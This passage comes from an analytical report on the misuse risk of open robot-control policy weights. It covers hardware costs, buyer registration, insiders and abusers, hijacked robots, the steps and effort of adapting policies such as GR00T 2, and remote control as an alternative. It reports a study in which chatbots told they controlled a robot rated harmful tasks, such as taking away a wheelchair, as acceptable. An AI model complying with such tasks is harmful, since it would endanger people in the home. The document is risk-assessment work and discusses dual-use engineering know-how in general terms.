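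The basic R1 and G1 come with a manual controller. So for now, the cheapest walking robots make remote control easier to obtain but are less useful to someone who wants to use downloaded weights. In the model of expected incidents, joystick users have a higher chance of obtaining a suitable robot than policy users.

Low-cost humanoids that accept the owner's software may soon be available. CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) covers a version of the R1 with two arms on a fixed or wheeled base, and every model in that series accepts the owner's software. Hobby arms have always allowed owners to run their own software.

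### Why hardware slows attackers, and why it will slow them less

Anyone can download a policy without giving a name. To buy a Go2 robot from Unitree's online shop, a customer pays $2,800 plus $399 to $1,000 for shipping, provides a working phone number and email address, may wait up to a month for dispatch, and cooperates with customs. Each step takes time and creates a record. Police can seize the robot before an attack, or recover it afterwards and trace the buyer. Each replacement or additional robot costs about as much as the first, while copying a policy is free.

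Humanoid robot prices are falling quickly. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about 593,000 yuan ($87,000) in 2023 and 167,000 yuan ($25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. Part of that drop is probably due to Unitree adding smaller models. By late 2025, the average robot cost Unitree only 62,200 yuan to make, so prices could fall further. Another company, Noetix, sells a small consumer humanoid for 9,998 yuan, or less than $1,500.

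More capable machines are getting cheaper too. The robot maker ENGINEAI says the cost of a humanoid that can do practical work has fallen below 100,000 yuan (TechNode, *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000*, 2026). Delivery is also getting faster, at least in China, where Unitree cut the R1's starting price by a quarter in June and began immediate delivery (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026).

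Purchase records also give less warning as more people own robots. China Daily cites industry figures of 14,400 humanoids shipped in China in 2025, with output expected to pass 100,000 in 2026. In November, Unitree launched a robot dog as a collectible for 43,900 yuan and took 1,000 orders on the first day, according to Global Times' *Unitree's first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). The dog weighs 19 kilograms and moves at two metres a second. An investigator who recovers one after an attack could still look for its buyer, but the purchase would not have seemed suspicious beforehand. Theft and second-hand sales will also become easier, and the maker may have no record of either.

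### Could sellers screen their customers?

Gene synthesis companies can screen orders by comparing the DNA sequence a customer requests with sequences from known pathogens. An order for a robot arm reveals very little about the danger, because a school, a bakery and an attacker might all buy the same arm. The seller can ask who the customers are and what they want the arm for, but can't verify the intended use from the product they order.

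Parts would be even harder to screen, because a rule that flagged orders for them would mostly flag carmakers and students. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, told China Daily that more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gear reducers, can come from existing suppliers to electric-vehicle makers. Hobbyists can build a pair of SO-101 arms from a $259 kit with 12 small motors and printed parts.

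China has built something close to a control point for finished humanoid robots. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a platform led by a standards committee of the industry ministry gives each robot a permanent 29-character identity code. The accompanying standard requires companies to register every humanoid sold or used in China in a product information system. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorization and must relink the code and retest the robot. By June 2026 the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

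The scheme works more like vehicle registration than DNA screening. The head of the committee justified it partly on the grounds that it is hard to decide whether the user or the maker is at fault after an accident. Registration can help investigators trace a robot and may deter buyers who know they could be traced, but it does not assess a buyer's intentions. It also covers only humanoids, so it excludes quadrupeds and home-built arms.

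Screening buyers seems most feasible for strong, mobile robots that accept outside software. Few companies make them, and customers for Unitree's EDU humanoids already have to talk to a salesperson, who could ask for proof of identity and institutional affiliation. Makers can also limit what a robot does after the sale. For example, Unitree restricts the mobile-data function on exported Go2s to some Asian regions and 43 European countries, excluding Ukraine. But on its product pages, Unitree only asks users not to make dangerous modifications.

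A check of this kind would hinder people who use joysticks as well as those who use open policies, so it could reduce the total risk from robots even if releasing weights adds no risk. Perlo and colleagues instead recommend mandatory testing and certification, which could make robots safer and more secure but would not identify a customer who means harm.

### An outsider who brings a robot

Ordinary building security works well against this person. A closed door stops a standard Go2, and Unitree says the robot can climb steps up to 15 or 16 centimetres high, lower than many household stairs. The basic R1 has no dexterous hands and runs for about an hour. A locked building with a guard would stop either robot more easily than a human intruder.

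Premise 2 offers much less protection in a park or a street, where a robot can go almost anywhere its owner can. The robot lets an attacker stay away from the scene, which may make an attack more tempting and an arrest harder. But this advantage comes mainly from the hardware rather than the policy weights, since an attacker could stay just as far away by controlling the robot remotely, as long as the connection lasts.

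### Insiders and household members

The same situation can give a person who wants to do harm both a robot and access to the target, removing both barriers at once. A warehouse employee may work every day beside a machine far stronger than any in the table. An abusive partner may have bought the household's robot to do chores.

Abusers already use smart devices to control victims' heating and lights or to record them. The University of Nottingham's *Emerging technologies in domestic scenarios*, a project on design guidelines for home robots, describes this misuse and warns that robots could serve the same purpose.

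Azeem, Hundt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, King's College London and the University of Birmingham tested whether AI models would comply with this kind of request in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). They wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, workplace sabotage and domestic abuse, and gave them as text to four chatbots available in December 2023. The test used no physical robot, but the prompt told each chatbot that it controlled one with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of the scene. The chatbots rated how difficult each task would be and, in one of the two conditions, also rated whether it was acceptable.

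All four chatbots approved at least one harmful task.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

The only task that all four chatbots rated acceptable was taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, away from its user. This takes little strength and no break-in, so the need for hardware and access doesn't make it much harder for someone in the same home. The ratings depended heavily on wording. The chatbots usually rejected a task when the prompt named the crime, but two of them accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Mistakes fell from about a fifth of all ratings to an eighth when the prompt asked about acceptability.

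Azeem and colleagues measured written ratings and did not test whether a robot could carry out any of the tasks. Lindahl (2025) therefore overstates the result in Carnegie Mellon's own account of the study, writing that robots powered by popular AI models failed the tests. The researchers ran each prompt once per condition, on models that are now three years old, and judged a model unsafe after a single failure. They also acknowledge that some descriptions are ambiguous. Their blackmail task, in which the robot shows someone a photograph and asks for $200, could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

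The study is still good evidence that model refusals were an unreliable barrier against people with household access. It is weaker evidence about open robot policies because it tested general chatbots, three of them from companies that run their own services. An abuser who can give a home robot ordinary instructions may not need downloaded weights.

Open weights could help an abuser avoid being noticed. At first, human operators will control NEO for some of its work, and an operator might refuse an abusive request or report it. If the abuser runs a policy on their own computer, no operator will see the request. The abuser would need a robot that accepts outside software and the skill to adapt the policy, which many will lack. An abuser could also take away a victim's cane by hand, so the robot mainly lets them act or keep watch while they are away.

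### A robot that someone else takes over

A hospital, factory or home may already have a robot that an outsider could control without buying one or entering the building. Commercial robots have had security flaws that could let people misuse them. An intruder who gains full control of a robot is using the owner's machine in the owner's building, so premises 1 and 2 no longer offer any protection.

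Open policy weights do not help anyone break into a robot, and they probably add little once someone has. An intruder who can see through the cameras and move the joints can already control the robot remotely. The robot may also have a policy that its maker trained for that body, which is likely to work better than a general-purpose one downloaded from elsewhere. To replace it, the intruder would have to adapt another policy and find a computer to run it on.

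The weights might help an intruder who loses the connection to the robot or wants it to do a task that its built-in software does not support. They could help more if someone took over many robots of the same model, because one adapted policy might run on all of them. The policy would have to be reliable enough to work without supervision.

### Where the two premises hold

Hardware and access are strong barriers against a lone outsider who wants to hurt someone or wreck property inside a locked building. In public places, hardware is the main remaining barrier, and the weakness of cheap robots limits the damage more than their price does. A well-funded group could easily pay $60,000 for a programmable humanoid, but if it needed many, delivery times and purchase records might still hinder it.

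The need for hardware and access to the target offers little protection against insiders, abusive household members or intruders who control a working robot. At home, the possible harms are mostly surveillance, intimidation and interference with things a person depends on. In a factory, they can include serious injury because the machines are stronger. How much danger open weights add depends on how hard a policy is to adapt and whether these people already have an easier way to do the same harm.

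## The engineering needed to adapt an open policy

Premise 3 is true of every current open policy, because somebody has to adapt the policy to a particular robot and task. But the argument holds only if this work is hard enough to stop people who already have a robot and access to a target. Righetti and Boulanin expect the work to become easier as models become "misuse-ready". Harmless tasks require much the same work, so ordinary robotics experiments give some idea of how hard it is.

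### Six steps from a download to a working robot

Suppose a hobbyist owns a small robot arm and wants it to put clean spoons in a cutlery tray, a task the downloaded policy has never done on that arm.

The hobbyist starts by matching the policy to the arm's body, or embodiment. Software must send each number that the policy outputs to the right joint, in the right units and as the right kind of command, such as a target angle instead of a speed. *GR00T N1* likens the available robot data to separate islands because robots differ so much in their sensors, joints and control modes. If the arm is a popular model, somebody has probably published the settings, and the hobbyist may only need to choose a configuration file. For an unusual arm, the hobbyist has to write and test this software, which takes programming skill and some knowledge of motor controllers.

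Even correct commands can produce the wrong motion. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu et al., 2026) points out that the same control objective makes a humanoid move differently when the ground, the load or the motors' response changes. An arm with worn motors might stop short of the spoon it is reaching for, even though the policy aimed correctly.

Many policies use one camera beside the table and another on the robot's wrist. Mounting them takes little skill, but their position matters a great deal. In *RoboLab*, the paper that introduced the RoboLab-120 benchmark, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) moved each camera of a simulated arm away from its normal position and angle. They used two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The policies had already received further training on recordings from the same type of arm.

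| Policy | Success with the external camera moved | Success with the wrist camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 60% |
| π0-FAST (a variant of π0) | 45% | 25% |
| π0 | 50% | 10% |

Most of the successful attempts with a displaced wrist camera were ones in which the camera had barely moved. This is likely because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so a policy learns to judge the last few centimetres from that view. π0.5 handled changes in lighting and background better, succeeding at least 90% of the time under altered lighting and 85% of the time against new backgrounds.

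The percentages are rough because Yang and colleagues ran few attempts per condition. They warn that with ten attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. But all three policies did worse with the wrist camera moved, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The hobbyist can reduce the problem by fixing the camera in place before recording training data, because fine-tuning should then teach the policy the new view. Camera sensitivity is therefore mainly a barrier for someone who wants to skip fine-tuning or whose camera gets moved afterward.

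The hobbyist then records demonstrations, usually by steering the arm through the task while software saves the images, joint angles and commands. This takes practice and patience more than technical knowledge. The spoons should start in different places from one demonstration to the next, and the policy can learn clumsy movements from poor demonstrations. Free software makes recording easier. NVIDIA and Hugging Face, for example, have added the Isaac Teleop remote-control tools to the LeRobot library, along with the GR00T N1.7 model. NVIDIA still describes the cost and fragmentation of data, computing and validation tools as an obstacle to robot development.

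Filming a person's hands would be easier than steering a robot to collect training data, but a hand and a two-fingered gripper move differently. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes mapping one to the other as a major research challenge that normally takes manual engineering. The paper also reports that a policy begins to learn from human video without special methods once its earlier training covers enough scenes, tasks and robot bodies. If so, anyone who downloads the weights will have less of this engineering to do as developers train on more varied data.

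Collecting demonstrations may be harder for an attacker than for a hobbyist, who can record them in the place where the arm will work. An outsider usually can't record inside someone else's building, so they have to do it elsewhere and rely on the policy to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. A warehouse employee or a member of the household may not have this problem.

Fine-tuning now mostly means running published code, and it can greatly improve performance. In ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a robotics club's security group tested the open model of that name on a simulated Google robot that had to pick up a drink can. The downloaded model failed all 20 attempts, while a version fine-tuned on recordings from that type of robot succeeded in all 20. NVIDIA had also published the fine-tuned version, so the group did not have to do the fine-tuning. For a common robot and a common task, adaptation may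 therefore require only another download. ETHRC also examined how narrowly the fine-tuned model had fitted its training data, since a model can score perfectly on a familiar test and still fail when the test changes slightly.

The fine-tuned policy must also compute each chunk of movements before the arm finishes the previous one, or the arm will pause. A pause matters little when the arm is handling spoons, but it matters a lot if the target is moving or the robot has to balance. The hobbyist can reduce these pauses by using a smaller model, a faster graphics card or longer chunks, but longer chunks make the arm slower to react when something moves. Developers supply much of the software for this step too. For example, NVIDIA provides a program that runs GR00T N1.7 on a server and responds to requests from the robot.

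The last step, finding out why the robot fails and fixing it, needs the most experience and has no fixed end point. A robot might fail to put a spoon in the tray because of a loose camera, a wrong unit, too few demonstrations or an ambiguous instruction. Yang and colleagues recorded policies that grasped the wrong object, dropped things early or hit obstacles with the gripper. On complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 13.5% of the time but earned 44% of the available partial credit, so it often got part of the way and then failed. Vaguer instructions cut its overall success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%.

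Diagnosing such failures can be laborious. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested GR00T N1.6 on a physical SO-101 arm. Researchers manually reviewed every failed attempt on three kinds of placement task to determine whether the policy had misinterpreted the instruction, missed the grasp or put the object in the wrong place. A misuser who needed only an occasional success could skip this work, but a robot that failed in public might reveal the plan.

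### GR00T 2: a new task from five demonstrations

In November 2026, NVIDIA announced a model that makes several of these steps much shorter. GR00T 2 is a world-action model, so it can learn from video of people. Yi (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, lists three sources of training data:

- about 403,000 hours of video filmed from people's own point of view;
- 10,000 hours of demonstrations in which people used handheld grippers;
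- 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots.

More human video appears to improve performance. In a controlled comparison on 72 tasks with real robots, average progress through the tasks rose from 50% to 70% when NVIDIA increased the amount of human video. Progress includes partly finished tasks, so it is not a success rate. This fits an earlier result for GR00T N1.7, where average task completion more than doubled when NVIDIA increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

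NVIDIA then tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had not performed before. With no demonstrations of the task (zero-shot), the model succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. Fine-tuning on one demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and fine-tuning on five raised it to 95%.

*Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's own announcement (Docca, 2026), instead reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks zero-shot at least once. This is compatible with a 40% average but sounds better. Ten tasks never worked, and if each task had the same number of attempts, the other 40 worked about half the time on average. A person who needs a particular new task to work therefore still has good reason to record demonstrations.

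According to Yi, the five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and a lightweight form of fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. The demonstrations therefore averaged less than 36 seconds each, so the tasks were short. The three minutes don't include setting up the robot or repeating bad recordings.

A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on the Jetson Thor computer aboard a Unitree G1 humanoid. It makes a prediction in about 124 milliseconds, and a faster low-level controller turns that prediction into whole-body movement. Someone adapting the model for this robot and computer would not have to work out how to run it fast enough.

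GR00T 2 can also learn a task from a person or a different robot, which NVIDIA calls X-Adapt. An arm called YAM assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after the model was trained on demonstrations people made with handheld grippers. Docca describes this kind of transfer as working without robot demonstrations, which here means demonstrations of the new task. Yi notes that the model still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adjust to its hardware. The owner of an unusual robot would have to collect that data first, and the three-minute figure does not include it.

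It is less clear how much general data a new body needs. The best published comparison is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot itself but is not open. Google DeepMind (2026) says it can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. If GR00T 2 needs a similar amount, adapting it to a new body would take about a day of recording, plus the work of connecting the policy to the robot.

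NVIDIA also made failures easier to handle by putting a general reasoning model above GR00T 2. The reasoning model plans the task, checks progress and calls other tools if, for example, a part falls. In 100 attempts to assemble each of three kinds of toys, the two models together succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy, compared with 71 to 84 times for GR00T 2 alone. This improvement came from the second model rather than the robot policy's weights.

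The table lists the work and any times the developers reported. The skill ratings are judgements based on what each step involves.

| Step | Skill needed | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Match the policy to the robot | low for a popular robot, high for an unusual one | a few hours of data for a new body (Gemini Robotics On-Device 2) |
| Place and calibrate cameras | moderate | – |
| Record demonstrations | low, with practice | under 3 minutes of data for five (GR00T 2) |
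| Fine-tune | low if the published code works | about 30 minutes (GR00T 2) |
| Run the model fast enough | low on supported computers, moderate elsewhere | – |
| Find and fix failures | high | open-ended |

The reported times are shortest for the steps that developers can standardize. They are a poor guide to the hours a beginner might lose to a wrong setting or a loose camera, because NVIDIA's staff are experienced. NVIDIA also chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. Even so, adapting a policy is clearly getting easier, and other developers report similar progress. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learns from one or a few demonstrations. This ability apparently came from pretraining on large amounts of physical interaction data, without any special method.

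NVIDIA planned to publish GR00T 2's weights, code and adaptation recipes in December 2026. In mid-November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the company had not yet announced a licence. NVIDIA's 1 December press release lists GR00T 2 among its open models, but there was no sign of a public download by 5 December. Until the weights appear, people outside NVIDIA and its partners have to work with older open policies and cannot check the five-demonstration result themselves.

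### Project Fetch: programming a robot dog

A person without robotics training can also get help from a general AI model. Anthropic tested how much this helps in an experiment with an off-the-shelf robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes the experiment and a follow-up.

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split employees who were not robotics experts into two teams. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, and the other had only the internet. Both began by driving a robot dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect to its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), write their own program for steering it by hand, track its path and detect a beach ball. Finally, they had to combine these steps into a program that fetched the ball autonomously.

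The team with Claude finished more of the work. It took 181 minutes on the four programming tasks that both teams completed, compared with 361 minutes for the team without Claude. Much of the difficulty was in the early steps. The people struggled to choose between several ways of connecting to the sensors, and Opus 4.1 by itself also got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

Anthropic repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model finished the four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without Claude. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude, and much of the code worked on the first try.

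The model still could not fetch the ball reliably. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams had also failed to program this step, although people steering by hand managed it after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. To fetch the ball, the robot must detect that it has rolled off course and adjust the next push, and connecting a camera does not involve this kind of feedback. The result is also six months old, and newer general models have since controlled robot arms in demonstrations.

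Project Fetch is persuasive about the speed of integration work but supports only narrow conclusions. Each condition had one team, so a single good programmer could have considerably changed the comparison between human teams, even with random assignment. Opus 4.7 had three trials, all on one type of robot. Its lead over the human teams is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the factor of 19 could be quite different for another team or robot.

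Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as training a policy that decides how the legs move. Claude sent commands to the manufacturer's existing walking system. The experiment therefore covers connecting sensors and writing control software, but not collecting demonstrations or fine-tuning a policy for a new body.

### Better policies and better coding help

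Adapting a robot policy has become easier because better policies need fewer demonstrations and handle more situations without extra training, and because general coding models write the connecting software, find errors and explain unfamiliar equipment. Only the first reason involves releasing robot weights.

Project Fetch is an example only of coding help. The experiment used no open robot policy, and Claude is a model hosted by Anthropic. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, with no concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics. Opus 4.7 would still have finished the four tasks in under ten minutes if every robot developer had kept its weights private.

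GR00T 2, by contrast, needs few demonstrations because of the policy itself. Its developers trained it on 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robot data, which would take one person nearly 12 years of full-time work to record. A coding model cannot supply those recordings or the movement skills the policy learned from them. Once NVIDIA publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them will get those skills without collecting the data.

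Some work combines both causes. For AIBuildAI's *Robot World Model (Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B fine-tune)*, an AI agent fine-tuned an open NVIDIA model by itself in a 29-hour run on eight data-centre chips. The project relied on both the downloadable weights and the agent's engineering. The resulting model predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given movement. AIBuildAI judged it by the quality of the predicted video, so it is not evidence that an agent can get a physical robot working. Docca reports that NVIDIA's latest simulation software also lets researchers use agents to set up training environments.

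Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, says in 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) that robot research is no longer an elite sport because advances in frontier reasoning models have lowered the barrier to developing robots. Fan himself presented the robot policy GR00T 2, so he had little reason to understate its contribution. Still, this is an expert's impression, and it does not show how much of the savings comes from reasoning models and how much from the robot policy.

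An example with invented numbers shows why dividing them is difficult. Suppose a new task on a new robot takes the following hours of work.

| | Without coding help | With coding help |
|---|---|---|
| Without open weights | 1,000 | 400 |
| With open weights | 100 | 20 |

Open weights and coding help together save 980 hours. Open weights save 900 hours without coding help, but only 380 with it. Since general coding models are already widely available, the 380-hour figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish in late 2026. Attributing all 980 hours to the release would include savings that people would have had anyway.

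However, a release that saves an attacker fewer hours does not necessarily add less risk. A would-be attacker who gives up on any project that takes more than 50 hours might need both open weights and coding help to stay within that limit. Withholding either would then stop this person. The marginal calculation should attribute all of the risk from this attacker to the release, even though coding help is also necessary, because the developer controls the release but not the availability of coding models.

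The row "without open weights" also assumes that no other policy is public, but Praxis-1, π0.5 and others already are, so a new release should be compared with them. If the best existing policy reduces the work to 30 hours with coding help, a new one that needs 20 saves ten hours, which is not enough to move this attacker across the threshold. GR00T 2's release would matter more if older open policies need far more demonstrations to reach the same reliability. NVIDIA's tests suggest that they do, but outsiders have not yet confirmed it.

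Keeping a policy closed does not necessarily make it harder to adapt. Google DeepMind limits who can get On-Device 2 by offering it only to early-access partners. But the model adapts quickly, so a partner does about as little work as someone who downloads an equally good open policy.

No published experiment has compared people working with and without coding models, and with and without open weights, in all four combinations, so it is unknown how much of the time saved comes from open weights. The available evidence suggests that the share varies by step. Coding models probably account for most of the time saved on connecting sensors and writing software, and pretrained policies for most of the time saved on collecting demonstrations. Neither has yet removed the need for hands-on work with cameras, unusual robot bodies or failures that appear only on the physical machine.

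For premise 3, this means engineering is a weaker barrier for someone with a popular robot, a short task and a place to practise than for someone with an unfamiliar machine and no access to the site beforehand. Robot control by other methods has also become easier to engineer. In Project Fetch, Claude wrote a working program for steering the robot dog by hand. A person with a robot and a coding model may therefore get remote control within minutes and have less reason to adapt a policy.

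## Remote and scripted control as existing alternatives

Premise 4 is that anyone with the robot, the access and the skill can already cause the same harms through remote or scripted control. Whether this is true depends on the task. One person with a joystick can easily drive a robot into a shelf of glassware, but would struggle to run fifty robots at once. A script can repeat a motion perfectly only while the shelf stays in the same place.

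### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods for a person who already has a suitable robot. The entries are judgements. "Open policy" means a policy that somebody has already adapted to the robot.

| | Remote control | Scripted control | Open policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | one per robot | none while it runs | none if it is reliable, otherwise one for several robots |
| Radio or network link | needed throughout | not needed | not needed if the model runs on the robot |
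| Skill | steering | programming | adapting the policy and fixing failures |
| Surprises | handles them well | barely handles them | handles some |
| Precision | limited by camera views and delay | high if everything is in its expected place | uneven |
| Speed | slow for handling objects | as fast as the motors allow | limited by computing time |
| Traces | signal, controller, robot | program, robot | training recordings, computer, robot |

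Remote control fails when the robot loses its link to the operator. Russia's Uran-9, a heavily armed ground robot, lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. Communications technology has since improved, and BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* gives this as the reason ground robots in Ukraine have moved from carrying supplies to fighting.

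On a factory line, where every part arrives in the same position, a script is more precise than either a joystick or a policy. Where positions vary, a policy works better, but even the best open model on RoboLab-120 fails more than half the time.

Investigators can sometimes detect the signal from a remotely controlled machine or find the operator nearby. But *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief on extremists' use of drones, cites some 350 drone intrusions at 100 US military installations in 2024 whose operators the authorities could not identify despite weeks of investigation. A robot that runs a script or a policy on board doesn't need to send a signal. It can still leave evidence, and a policy probably leaves more than a script, because somebody had to record demonstrations and fine-tune a model. Europol, the European Union's police agency, wants police to recover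 drones intact so that they can extract data and identify who controlled them (Unmanned Airspace, *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*), and the same approach would work for a walking robot.

### What people have done with remotely controlled robots

In October 2026, a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall groped a 16-year-old girl on a street in Cologne. According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), the suspects are the robot's presumed owner, who is 16, and a 19-year-old companion, and they reportedly streamed the incident online. Police seized the robot and both suspects' phones. Investigators were still checking whether somebody had programmed the movements beforehand or was controlling the robot live. Either method of control would support premise 4.

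Armed groups have used remotely controlled weapons on the ground for more than a decade. *Terrorist and Insurgent Teleoperated Sniper Rifles and Machine Guns* (Bunker and Keshavarz, 2016) lists 21 systems used by terrorist and insurgent groups, and leaves out many others because the images could not be linked to a group.

States have gone further and used ground robots as weapons. Dallas police killed a suspect with a robot during a standoff in 2016 (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). In Ukraine, one armed ground robot reportedly held a position for about 45 days, and in January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted vehicle, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. None of these cases is misuse in the sense of premise 4, but they show that a person can remotely use lethal force through a ground robot without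 a learned policy.

The record for drones is much longer. McDermott and Bonello (2026), in *The InSight Take*, describe criminal groups in Mexico, Brazil and Colombia that use commercial drones for surveillance and for attacks on rivals, security forces and civilians. Amaya (2026) reports in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* that footage from one large police raid showed a bomb falling towards the officers. According to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, an armed group used a drone to kill three US service members in Jordan in January 2024. According to Riehle's (2026) summary in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Europol dates organised crime's use of unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water to 2022, and believes police have limited capacity to counter it at scale.

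Drones show that remote control is enough for harms that involve only watching a place or carrying something to it, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that need hands. A drone pilot only has to choose a direction, because the drone touches nothing in open air and its own software keeps it level. A robot hand has to touch objects, and a small error in position or force can make it drop them or knock them over. Getting to the object is also harder on the ground. Grand-Clément and Bajon (2023), in *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, note that wheels are the most power-efficient option but cope less well off-road, while tracks are noisy and use a lot of power.

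The success of drones also reduces what a manipulation policy could add. Anyone who wants to film a building or drop something on it can use a drone, which is cheaper than a humanoid and needs no policy to fly.

None of these accounts mentions an open manipulation policy. This is only weak evidence that such policies add little danger, because capable open policies are recent and records of robot misuse are patchy. Police might also fail to detect that a policy was used. In Cologne, they had the robot and still did not know at first how the suspects had controlled it.

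### Can misusers steer well?

Soldiers and trained police achieved some of these results, and an angry employee with a joystick might be far less effective. If so, premise 4 compares open policies with a level of skill that most misusers lack.

Some evidence supports this objection. *ASAP-MO* (2025), a project on robots for disaster response, estimates that mastering remote control of a single robot takes years of training, because the operator has to piece together the scene from several sensors despite delay and interference. In a user study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experts guided a robot away from the place where it was failing, while novices and people with intermediate skill often chose poor waypoints that sent it on detours. An analysis by the Council of Europe concludes that terrorists' adoption of new technology depends heavily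 on context, so the existence of a tool does not mean that they will use it, or use it well.

Paterson and Khalil's list of plots outside war zones adds little further support. Most of the plans to attack with a drone failed, and attackers succeeded more clearly when they used drones to scout, as the Christchurch mosque attacker did in 2019. But in most of the failed plots, police made arrests before anyone flew, so they are weak evidence about piloting. An open policy would not have helped those plotters, and the extra weeks spent buying equipment and recording demonstrations could have given police more time.

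Many harms also don't require mastery. Hitting something once, as a vandal might, takes less skill than searching a collapsed tunnel without losing the robot, as a disaster-response operator must. With some practice, the non-experts in Project Fetch steered a robot dog well enough to bring back a ball. Misusers can also buy skill, since drone pilots already sell their services online, according to Europol as quoted by Tangermann in *Crimes of the Future*. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) found in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* that armed groups in Myanmar have learned drone skills through open sources and informal networks.

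The objection is right that the baseline should use the success rate a particular person would achieve with a joystick or script, not an expert's. The policy's success rate needs the same correction, since a beginner would probably do worse with it than NVIDIA's engineers. Someone who finds a joystick difficult will usually find fine-tuning harder, though they may not need to fine-tune if someone else has already published a policy for that robot and task.

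### One person, one robot and a good link

Suppose a warehouse employee wants to use a mobile robot with an arm to destroy stock. The employee can see through the robot's cameras, the connection is reliable, and nobody else is watching.

Suppose there are 100 such people. Ninety steer well enough to succeed 80% of the time, and ten are clumsy and succeed 20% of the time. These numbers are invented. Without an open policy, they give $90 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.2 = 74$ incidents. Now suppose an open policy works 40% of the time for anyone, which is GR00T 2's average on new tasks without demonstrations. The ten switch to it, the ninety keep steering by remote control, and the total rises to 76. The release adds less than 3%, and even this assumes that all ten get a policy running.

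Open policy weights add almost no risk when a person is operating the robot remotely, because that person is already doing the policy's job of watching the scene and deciding what to do next. A policy could still take over a difficult grasp or save the person hours of steering. It might, for example, watch a house for a week, although a hidden camera would do that more cheaply.

A much better policy, with 90% reliability, would help all 100 people and raise the total from 74 to 90. That is a larger effect, but still an increase of about a fifth in harm that people could mostly do anyway.

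### The same person without a reliable link

Now suppose the robot has to work in a basement where the signal keeps dropping. Let $L$ be the chance that the link lasts long enough to finish the task. A skilled operator who succeeds 80% of the time with a good link succeeds here with probability $0.8L$. A script succeeds 10% of the time, because the objects are rarely where the programmer expected, and the open policy still succeeds 40% of the time.

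| Chance that the link lasts | Best existing method | With the open policy | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% (remote control) | 80% | 0 |
| 75% | 60% (remote control) | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% (remote control) | 40% | 0 |
| 25% | 20% (remote control) | 40% | 20 points |
| 0% | 10% (script) | 40% | 30 points |

The policy improves the chance of success only when the link lasts less than half the time, since $0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5$. With no link at all, it quadruples that chance. A policy this unreliable adds nothing for a skilled operator with a good connection, so its benefit depends entirely on how poor the link is.

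It is less clear how often misusers face this problem. They can sometimes wait for the connection to return, move closer or pick another target. Police also cannot always cut the link deliberately. Paterson and Khalil point out that Australia bans the possession and use of jamming devices outside narrow exemptions, and that attackers could choose frequencies that the authorities are reluctant to jam, such as those of mobile networks. Armies in Ukraine have also responded to jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control. The link is therefore the main obstacle for fewer misusers.

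The policy also has to run on the robot, because a workstation in another room would need a link too. Small models that can run on onboard computers, such as GR00T 2 Turbo, therefore matter more in this situation than larger, more accurate models that need a data-centre chip.

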